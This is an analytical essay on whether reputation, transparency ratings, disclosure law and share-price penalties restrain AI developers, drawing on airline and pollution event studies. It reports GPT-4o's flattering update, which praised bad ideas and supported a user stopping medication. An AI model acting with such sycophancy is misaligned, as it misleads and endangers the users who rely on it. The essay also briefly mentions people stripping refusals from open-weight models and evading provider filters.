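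In November 2024, more than two years after version 1.5 came out, models built on it were still the most popular way to make child abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to them, according to Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024). Offenders mostly used versions that someone had trained further on adult pornography, and some then trained them on real abuse images. Safer versions had been free to download for almost all that time, so the user who predicted that restrictions would keep people from upgrading was right at least about the people the restrictions were meant to stop.

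More recent figures show a large increase but don't separate open models from hosted ones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count covers only what its analysts found. Hosted systems can also produce sexual images of real people, as xAI's chatbot Grok did on a large scale around the start of 2026, but xAI could change Grok for all users at once.

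### When users punish caution

The condition for holding back assumed that a developer pays nothing for caution except the profit it forgoes. Stability AI's experience suggests another cost. If restricting a model brings its own reputational penalty, R, the developer holds back only when

**G + R < p × a × L**

R is often small, but it is almost certain and immediate. Users notice a refusal the first time they get one, but they can't see a catastrophe that a restriction prevented.

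OpenAI faced both kinds of anger over a single model within four months. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in trials seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

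So public criticism corrected a fault that users' approval had helped to create. People liked the flattering answers when they rated them one at a time, and the pattern looked ridiculous or dangerous only when they compared screenshots. This was also an easy case for public pressure to fix, because the failure was embarrassing, the model was hosted, and an earlier version was ready to restore.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had come to rely on GPT-4o for companionship and found GPT-5 cold, and others had built their work around the older model. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and he soon did.

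OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, not for safety, though it also advertised GPT-5 as less inclined to flatter. The protest therefore shows that users could quickly get a model restored, but not that they defeated a safety measure. Even so, the model's warmth was part of what worried its critics, and the users most attached to it, who may have been most at risk from it, had the strongest reason to complain. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then, the model had too few users for another protest to harm the company much.

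OpenAI had released the open-weight gpt-oss models two days before GPT-5. Altman had postponed them in July for more safety tests. Many hobbyists complained that the models refused harmless requests and spent much of their reasoning checking whether OpenAI's policy allowed an answer. Within days, some hobbyists had published altered versions that refused far less.

These complaints did OpenAI little visible harm, since people went on to download the larger model millions of times a month. They may matter more to a smaller developer, because hobbyists can choose among many free models, including Chinese ones that refuse less, and their early opinions affect which model other people build on. Their complaint was also partly justified, because a refusal that a criminal can remove in an afternoon does little to prevent misuse but still gets in a novelist's way.

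Anthropic drew a different complaint in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would give access only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their systems first. Some critics said the restriction was a bid for publicity, an accusation OpenAI had also faced in 2019 when it at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2.

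The accusation is plausible, because calling a model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that it is very powerful. That doesn't mean Anthropic invented the danger. It could have had a sincere reason to restrict the model and still have enjoyed the attention, and it was giving up sales to everyone it turned away. Such cynicism does weaken the case for relying on reputation, since a developer has less to gain by being careful if it expects people to dismiss its caution as marketing. Most of the people arguing about Mythos couldn't use it, so they relied mostly on Anthropic's own account and their existing opinion of the company.

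## What outsiders can see of a model's dangers

Public anger can restrain a developer only if somebody notices a problem and can show that the model caused it. This takes minutes when a model insults someone or invents a reference. If a model could help someone build a weapon, most of the evidence is in the developer's own test results and usage records, and the developer largely decides how much to publish.

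### Screenshots and expert tests

One screenshot was enough to show what was wrong with Microsoft's Tay, but a dangerous capability is much harder to demonstrate. Anyone can ask a public chatbot about pathogens, but it will probably refuse, and if it does answer, only a specialist can tell whether the answer would work. One of the better tests is an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers uses the model, another uses only the internet, and experimenters compare how well they do on a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. The difference is an estimate of what the model adds. Such trials are slow and need specialists to design and mark them. The developer can also test a version without safeguards, which outsiders usually can't get if the model is hosted. The developer has a good reason not to publish a full account of what the model got right, since it might help someone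 do harm.

Even the developer may not know what its test results mean. Anthropic said it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 as a precaution, not in response to a proven danger. The following month, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether labs' biorisk tests show how much a model would help an amateur develop a biological weapon.

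Outside reviewers can examine a developer's reasoning. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at Anthropic's finding that this model could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic on the public evidence but thought the finding relied too much on the subjective judgement of a few experts.

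METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also saw non-public material when it reviewed a different argument, Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the risk was high. Few customers are likely to cancel a subscription over that distinction, although it could matter a good deal to a regulator.

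Tracing a harm to a model is also difficult. If someone used AI advice to make a weapon, the weapon would probably show no sign of it. Investigators would need the attacker's computer or the developer's records to find out, and the attacker might have used several models.

Even a screenshot of a model's answer can lead outsiders to blame the wrong company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If the accusation is correct, anyone who posted one of those answers to embarrass Moonshot was posting Claude's output.

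### What Anthropic saw and published

Anthropic released a report on 10 September 2026 about misuse of Claude since December 2025, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. It describes five cases in which people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These users were working scientists studying viruses or toxins. Anthropic withheld their names, countries and institutions and did not claim that they intended any harm.

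Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because similar work can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen. The company became suspicious mainly because of context that would not have been obvious from a single answer. The users had evaded its ban on access from their countries, one project was to take place at a military institute, and one scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

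Anthropic's filters blocked the original request in one case and confined another researcher to the company's weakest models. In the two cases involving toxins, the work went ahead mostly unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep known weapons from novices, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but one operator returned within days.

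Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls, but said they did not show that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

The company could learn all this because Claude runs on its servers. As far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons. The company argues that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments can't, which seems right for hosted models.

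A developer that hosts its model still may not see everything users do with it. Under some arrangements Anthropic doesn't keep the content of customers' conversations, and one reseller used such a service to hide what scientists were asking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 contractors, a gap Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report.

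The developer of an open-weight model has much less information about misuse. In another case, Anthropic found a user in China building software to plan attacks on air defences. The user had connected the software to a second model, which they were running on a private network. Anthropic learned about the second model only because the user was also working with Claude. If that model was open-weight, as models on private networks usually are, its developer could truthfully say that it knew of no misuse.

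The developer that can detect misuse is also the one named in news coverage of it. In October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opened with the misuse of Claude, which is not an open-weight model. Anthropic had drawn a similar headline in February by publishing unfavourable test results. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Anthropic models had in some tests knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

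The blame in September was fairly mild. Volz's headline credits the company with blocking the attempts, as does Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). The Common Dreams article quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complaining that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". He was objecting more to the lack of a law than to anything Anthropic had done.

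Anthropic may even have benefited from the report, which makes the company look vigilant and mentions that when Claude refused requests from one reseller, the reseller sent them to a competitor's model. But the timing was delicate, because the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to WDBO, and its researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in protest that week.

In the condition for holding back, *a* is the chance that people will connect a harm to the developer's model, and *p* is the chance of the harm. A developer that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds raises *a*. Looking also lowers *p*, because the developer can ban the people responsible. Publishing does less to lower *p*, though it may help other companies recognise the same users. A developer that cared only about its reputation might therefore investigate thoroughly and say little. It could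 also keep *a* low by releasing the weights, without hiding anything.

### Whether bad marks change conduct

Outsiders have tried to supply the missing information. They test or grade companies, publish each company's results by name, and hope that the companies with poor results will improve.

The clearest evidence that this can work comes from facial analysis, an older kind of AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. All three companies' software did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from about 21% to 35%. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' updated software on the same photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. They also tested software from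 Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, second audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year, while the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos, were still making errors at about the rates the others had started with. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so the comparison can't show how much they had improved without being named. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their software to them. Still, public naming is a plausible reason for at least part of their improvement.

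This was a favourable case for an audit. The auditors could send photographs to the companies' services and count the mistakes, without seeing any internal records. Fixing the problem also improved the product for paying customers. But outsiders can't easily measure a dangerous capability, and removing it may make the model less useful.

Later efforts mostly grade what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and use of the models. The average score in this annual index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

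The rise in 2024 is some evidence that low scores change conduct. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public, and talked with many of them for months. Every company assessed in both years published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some companies set up internal procedures for answering. But part of the change came from companies writing down things they had never been asked, such as that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

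Much of the improvement did not last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy that year and added new companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 between 2023 and 2025, yet stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and emissions it had reported in 2024. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

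IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, an index can make a secretive company somewhat less secretive but gives the rest little reason to do better than their rivals.

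Releasing the weights did not make companies open about everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged a transparency score of only 30. Anyone can examine their models, but outsiders know little about how the companies built them or how people use them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing danger. Seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable AI, governance and openness, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

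| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one improved and four declined. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some companies had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. These promises could have restrained a release directly, but repeated public grading did not stop the companies from weakening or dropping them.

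Meta's better grade may owe something to the index, but it may also reflect legal pressure, since Meta and several rivals had published more detailed safety frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European laws. Participation in the institute's survey is similarly mixed. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the participation of five companies as a first and a gain for transparency. Five answered again in summer 2026, but xAI did not.

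There is reason for some caution about the grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still test its models carefully. The institute acknowledges that it can't check what companies report and must assume they are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret.

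Both indexes seem better at getting companies to answer questions than at changing which models they release. A low grade may also do little damage if nearly every company has one, because customers who want an A-graded company have none to switch to.

### What companies must tell investors

The law gives companies whose shares trade in the United States a stronger reason to disclose than a poor grade does. They must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and through it the public, about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead people.

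Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause. They collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used two Claude models to sort both into 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Share of incidents |
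| --- | --- |
| Both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 0.4% |
| Neither time | 50.0% |

For about half of the matched incidents, therefore, the company's filings covered that type of incident by the next report. This count is generous, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate answers can cover a particular chatbot's false claim without mentioning it. Companies reported the actual incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

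Coverage depended heavily on who was hurt. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when it could cost them money, which fits the rules' purpose of protecting investors. However, the researchers could not observe what each incident cost.

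Filings have improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-covered risks. But readers can't learn what a particular model can do from a sentence warning investors that criminals might misuse AI.

The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, they will have to publish similar warnings. Investors would then learn more about threats to the companies' profits, but not necessarily about threats to other people.

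### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer must provide | Who receives it |
| --- | --- |
| A framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The public |
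| A report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators | The public |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |

A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what it publishes, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The embarrassment of a public finding that it lied about a catastrophic risk might hurt it more.

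The public can read OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Under the framework, the risks OpenAI must manage include any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework also sets tiers of capability. In biology, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the third if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

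These definitions give critics a standard to hold OpenAI to. If the company said that a model had reached the third tier and released it anyway, people could object without knowing any biology. But OpenAI itself decides which tier a model has reached, using what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and SB 53 requires it to publish summaries but not the full results. Outsiders can therefore more easily tell when a developer has broken its stated rules than when it has misjudged its own model.

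The incident reports will inform the public even less. They go to state officials, who from 2027 must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Anonymity may encourage developers to report honestly, but it also keeps customers from knowing which company to avoid after a serious incident. SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to publish its five biological cases either, since Anthropic did not report that anyone had been hurt.

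Federal officials have also been seeking more information. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, assigned an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors with access to the full test results could challenge a developer's judgement in ways that graders of public documents can't. They would help the public challenge it only if they were free to publish their findings, including any the developer disliked.

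## How markets punished disasters in other industries

AI has caused too few catastrophes for anyone to measure how markets would punish the developer responsible. Airlines and chemical companies have had enough serious accidents for economists to estimate from share prices what such events cost the companies involved. On average, the companies lost only about 1% or 2% of their market value. In pollution cases, most of that loss seems to have been the expected cost of fines, damages and cleanup.

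### How an event study works

If a company's shares fall 4.5% on the day of an accident, the accident may not explain the whole fall, because the market may have been falling too. In an event study, researchers estimate how the shares would have moved without the accident and subtract that from how they did move. Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, use a standard formula:

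**abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)**

R is the percentage change in the company's share price that day, and M is the percentage change in the market as a whole. β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their average daily change apart from the market's effect. Nicolas and colleagues estimate α and β from 120 trading days before the event.

Suppose a company is worth $20 billion, its α is zero and its β is 1.5. On the day of the accident the market falls 1%, so the shares would ordinarily have fallen 1.5%. They fall 4.5% instead, so the abnormal return is −3% and the accident has cost shareholders about $600 million.

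Because share prices reflect expected profits, the $600 million is an estimate of how much investors expect the accident to reduce those profits, including through fines and damages. If the fines, damages and clean-up will probably cost $400 million, the remaining $200 million is the reputational penalty, which is L in the earlier condition for holding back.

*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* applies this method to companies that published false accounts. Their shares had been overpriced, so the calculation also removes the part of the fall that corrected the price. The remaining loss, about two-thirds of the total, was the reputational penalty. It was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

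The method counts any cost the researchers forget to subtract as lost reputation. A single event also proves little, since a company's shares can easily move 2% on a day when nothing has happened to it. Researchers therefore average over many events, but even the averages can mislead. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues studied incidents from 2012 to 2022. They corrected for wider swings in share prices around such events and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together. They then found no significant loss across the market, although earlier researchers had found one.

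### Airline crashes

Reputation should discipline airlines more easily than most industries, because everyone hears about a crash, investigators usually find the cause, and the victims are mostly customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* that airlines insure themselves against most of the direct costs of an accident but can't insure against passengers staying away. A fall in an airline's share price after a crash should therefore mostly reflect the later losses investors expect.

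In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) compares their results with those of Mitchell and Maloney (1989), who separated crashes caused by pilot error from crashes that were not the airline's fault.

| | Borenstein and Zimmerman | Mitchell and Maloney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents | 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard, 1962–85 | 34 crashes caused by pilot error, 1964–87 |
| Abnormal fall on the first day | 1.3% | 1.6% |
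| Abnormal fall over two days | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Average loss, in 1990 dollars | $12 million | $22 million to $31 million |

For another 22 crashes that weren't the airline's fault, Mitchell and Maloney found a fall about half as large, though the estimate was very imprecise. They concluded that investors don't penalise an airline for a crash it didn't cause. Regulation's *Flight Equity* (1987) describes research that reached the same conclusion, with a fall of 2.4% after pilot error and none after other crashes. But Rose notes that the difference between Mitchell and Maloney's two sets of crashes wasn't statistically significant, so investors may have treated them alike. It would be encouraging if investors did distinguish between them, because a penalty that depends on fault gives airlines a reason to be careful.

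Mitchell and Maloney estimated that after a crash caused by pilot error, higher insurance premiums would cost the airline about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in its market value. Lost reputation could account for at most the remaining $12 million to $21 million.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also looked at whether airlines lost passengers after accidents. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares and routes, accidents had practically no effect on demand. After 13 later accidents, the airline involved lost an average total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. That finding is barely statistically significant and rather puzzling, because it implies more than $100 million in lost revenue, far more than the fall in the airlines' share value. They judged shareholders' losses "quite small relative to the total social cost" of an accident.

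A more recent crash seems to fit the pattern. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter over Washington, killing 67 people. According to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025), the company's shares were 2.5% lower the next day and 4.5% lower four days later. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Analysts expected no lasting harm to the company.

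AI developers often resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, because other companies build services on their models. In May 1979, a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value, or roughly $100 million, in four trading days. It lost about another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. The share price recovered at least part of the loss when evidence began to point to poor maintenance.

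Ten years later another DC-10 crashed in Sioux City, Iowa. Early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system, yet McDonnell Douglas's shares fell 0.9% the next day, when the market fell 0.7%. In the first two weeks after the crash, a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. By the eighth week, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

Rose suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting largely to the FAA, because the grounding was costly in itself and the agency could have required expensive changes before allowing further sales. If so, even in the clearest case of a market punishing a manufacturer, investors were mostly anticipating what a regulator would do. Direct rules also seem to have made small commuter airlines safer. The FAA tightened its requirements for pilots, maintenance and equipment in the late 1970s, and the passenger death rate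 in 1979–85 was less than half that of 1970–78.

Reputation may still keep airlines careful despite these small losses. Passengers know that even a careful airline can have a crash, so one accident may not change their opinion of it much. They might still abandon an airline they believed had become reckless, and fear of this might be why few airlines become reckless. Event studies would then mostly measure reactions to bad luck. But as Rose says, the results are equally consistent with passengers not noticing how safe an airline is.

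The same uncertainty applies to AI, although a first catastrophe would probably change people's opinions more than another plane crash does. Nobody has a settled idea of how often to expect a catastrophe from a carefully run AI company.

Rose also found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its rate of fatal accidents the following year was more than 15% lower. The link seemed strongest among small and mid-sized airlines. This fits the theory that a company with little future profit to protect takes less care, but an airline short of cash may also be unable to afford the maintenance it wants to do.

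### Pollution and the downstream fishermen

Unlike airline passengers, people who live downstream of a factory often have no business to take away from it.

Lott, Karpoff and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999) examined 283 cases in which listed companies were accused of breaking environmental law between 1980 and 1991. In one, a company gave the government false data about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a river. In another, a storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma.

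The companies' shares had an average abnormal loss of 1.58% when the first report was an allegation, and 1.92% when it was a charge or a lawsuit. These losses are about as large as those after plane crashes. But Lott and colleagues found that the companies' legal costs were enough to account for them. The average fine or damage award was $9.4 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with an order was $60 million. A few huge cases raised both averages, and the medians were $600,000 and $8 million.

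Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, repeated the analysis with more cases and reached the same result. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more market value, as one would expect if investors were mainly estimating the legal costs. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same title, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had documented fines for only 148, so the comparison with legal penalties rests on less than a third of the cases.

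Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result and then tested it on newer data. In the newer data, share prices fell less and average legal penalties were higher, but there was still no significant reputational penalty.

Lott and colleagues explain this with the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the company's customers get the same plated metal as before and have no direct reason to pay less for it. Fraud, by contrast, harms the people the company deals with. In earlier work they cite, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty for companies that cheated private parties.

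Studies of online criticism can test this without subtracting fines. Nicolas and colleagues collected 114 million tweets about America's 100 largest listed companies and looked for sudden bursts of criticism of their environmental, social or managerial conduct. They discarded any burst within five trading days of an earnings report or a news story about a controversy, so that any remaining effect on share prices would mostly reflect reputation. Across 665 bursts, the shares fell by an average of 0.29%. For bursts about product liability, which concerns harm to customers, the average fall was 0.32%. The 253 bursts about the environment had no significant effect overall, and neither did those about pollution and waste.

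Customers can still have reasons to care about harm to strangers. Lott and colleagues mention boycotts, and the suspicion that a company falsifying its pollution records will also cut corners on its products. A waste company with a bad record may find it harder to get permission for its next site. These effects probably happen sometimes, but not often or severely enough to show up in the averages.

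### Who the victims of an AI catastrophe would be

Some disasters caused by AI would be like plane crashes in that the victims would be the company's own customers. If a hosted coding agent wiped the databases of thousands of businesses, those businesses could protect themselves by switching to another product.

If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the harm would be more like pollution, because most of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer. An airline passenger becomes safer by changing airlines, but a chatbot user who cancelled a subscription would still be exposed to whatever other people did with the developer's model. Users of an open-weight model may not have a subscription to cancel.

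People might still be so horrified by mass death that they would punish the developer even if doing so hurt them too. The pollution studies can't rule this out, because few of the violations they cover killed anyone. Business customers would also have a selfish reason to leave if they thought a government was about to shut the model down, as the FAA grounded the DC-10. This threat seems more dependable than outrage, but it requires a government with the power and will to act.

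If pollution is the right comparison, most of the deterrence will have to come from the law. Allmendinger and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from companies' silence about harms to society. They suggest that public authorities should make these harms expensive for companies. They point to existing powers such as those of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

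### When one accident harms a whole industry

A developer might also have to worry about its competitors' accidents. Rose found little evidence that a plane crash affects other airlines, but the 1979 grounding of the DC-10 was an exception. American Airlines, which had operated the crashed plane, lost 5.3% of its value, and other airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9%. Airlines without DC-10s lost nothing. When companies share a technology, trouble with it can hurt all of them, so each has a reason to watch the others.

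Nuclear power companies acted on that reason. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country.

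INPO sends teams to inspect and grade each plant, and the teams include experienced staff from other companies. It has presented the grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The public doesn't see the reports, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. But it also means that INPO relies on executives' reputations among their peers, with little pressure from customers.

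INPO also had powerful allies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and the industry's own insurer required INPO membership. In 1987 the Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already been urging the owner to improve, with little success. While the plant was closed, INPO sent the company a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

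In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from American members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other chemical companies' shares after Responsible Care began.

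These results suggest that the programme protected the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster. The two papers measure different things, however, and members may have become better at preventing accidents while doing little about routine emissions, in which case investors could have been right to worry less. But the results still give reason to doubt that a shared reputation will make companies careful, because a convincing promise may restore the reputation more easily than taking more care would.

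INPO was stronger than Responsible Care mainly because it inspected plants and because a company that ignored it risked trouble with its regulator and insurer. In the years King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care required no outside inspection and had no serious penalty for members who broke their promises. Nuclear operators also had similar plants and mostly served separate regions, so they could share what they knew about safety without losing customers to one another, while chemical companies made thousands of different products and often competed.

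Like the nuclear operators, the most advanced AI developers are few and use similar technology. But they compete fiercely for the same customers, so one developer's accident could bring the others business as well as suspicion. An AI equivalent of INPO would probably also need a regulator behind it that could stop a member from operating.

### Share prices after AI failures

Alphabet suffered the best-known loss after an AI error. In February 2023, its subsidiary Google published a promotional video in which its new chatbot, Bard, made a false claim about a space telescope. Le Jeune and colleagues write that the error contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Although the error hurt nobody, the fall was around 8% of the company's value, several times the average loss after a fatal plane crash.

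The mistake can only be said to have contributed to the $100 billion loss, because that figure is the total fall in the value of the shares, not an event study's estimate of the mistake's effect. Microsoft had presented a rival search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors were already worried that Google was falling behind. The mistake made that worry look justified. A company punished for being behind has a reason to release a better model quickly, and Google opened Bard to the public the following month.

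*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) reports an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and more recent ones reduced it more. Inaccurate services did the most damage, followed by unsafe services, privacy breaches and unfairness. This order roughly fits the pollution research, since an inaccurate service directly fails its users, while unfairness often harms someone else. Smaller companies lost a larger percentage of their value, so the largest developers may lose a smaller share from an ordinary failure than the average suggests.

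*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21%. It covers only five American companies, so one very bad case could account for most of the average. Companies with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, and some may have been in trouble before the incidents. Other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days, which is slight evidence that an AI failure can hurt a whole industry.

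Investors also seem to react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others (2026) that found smaller share-price falls in such cases. A developer could therefore limit the fall in its share price by adding a general warning to its annual report, without making its model any safer.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk to test whether shares more exposed to particular kinds of AI risk earn different returns. Whether they do depends on the kind of risk. The paper gives particular attention to a category whose news was largely about regulation and the information environment, which again suggests that investors watch what governments do.

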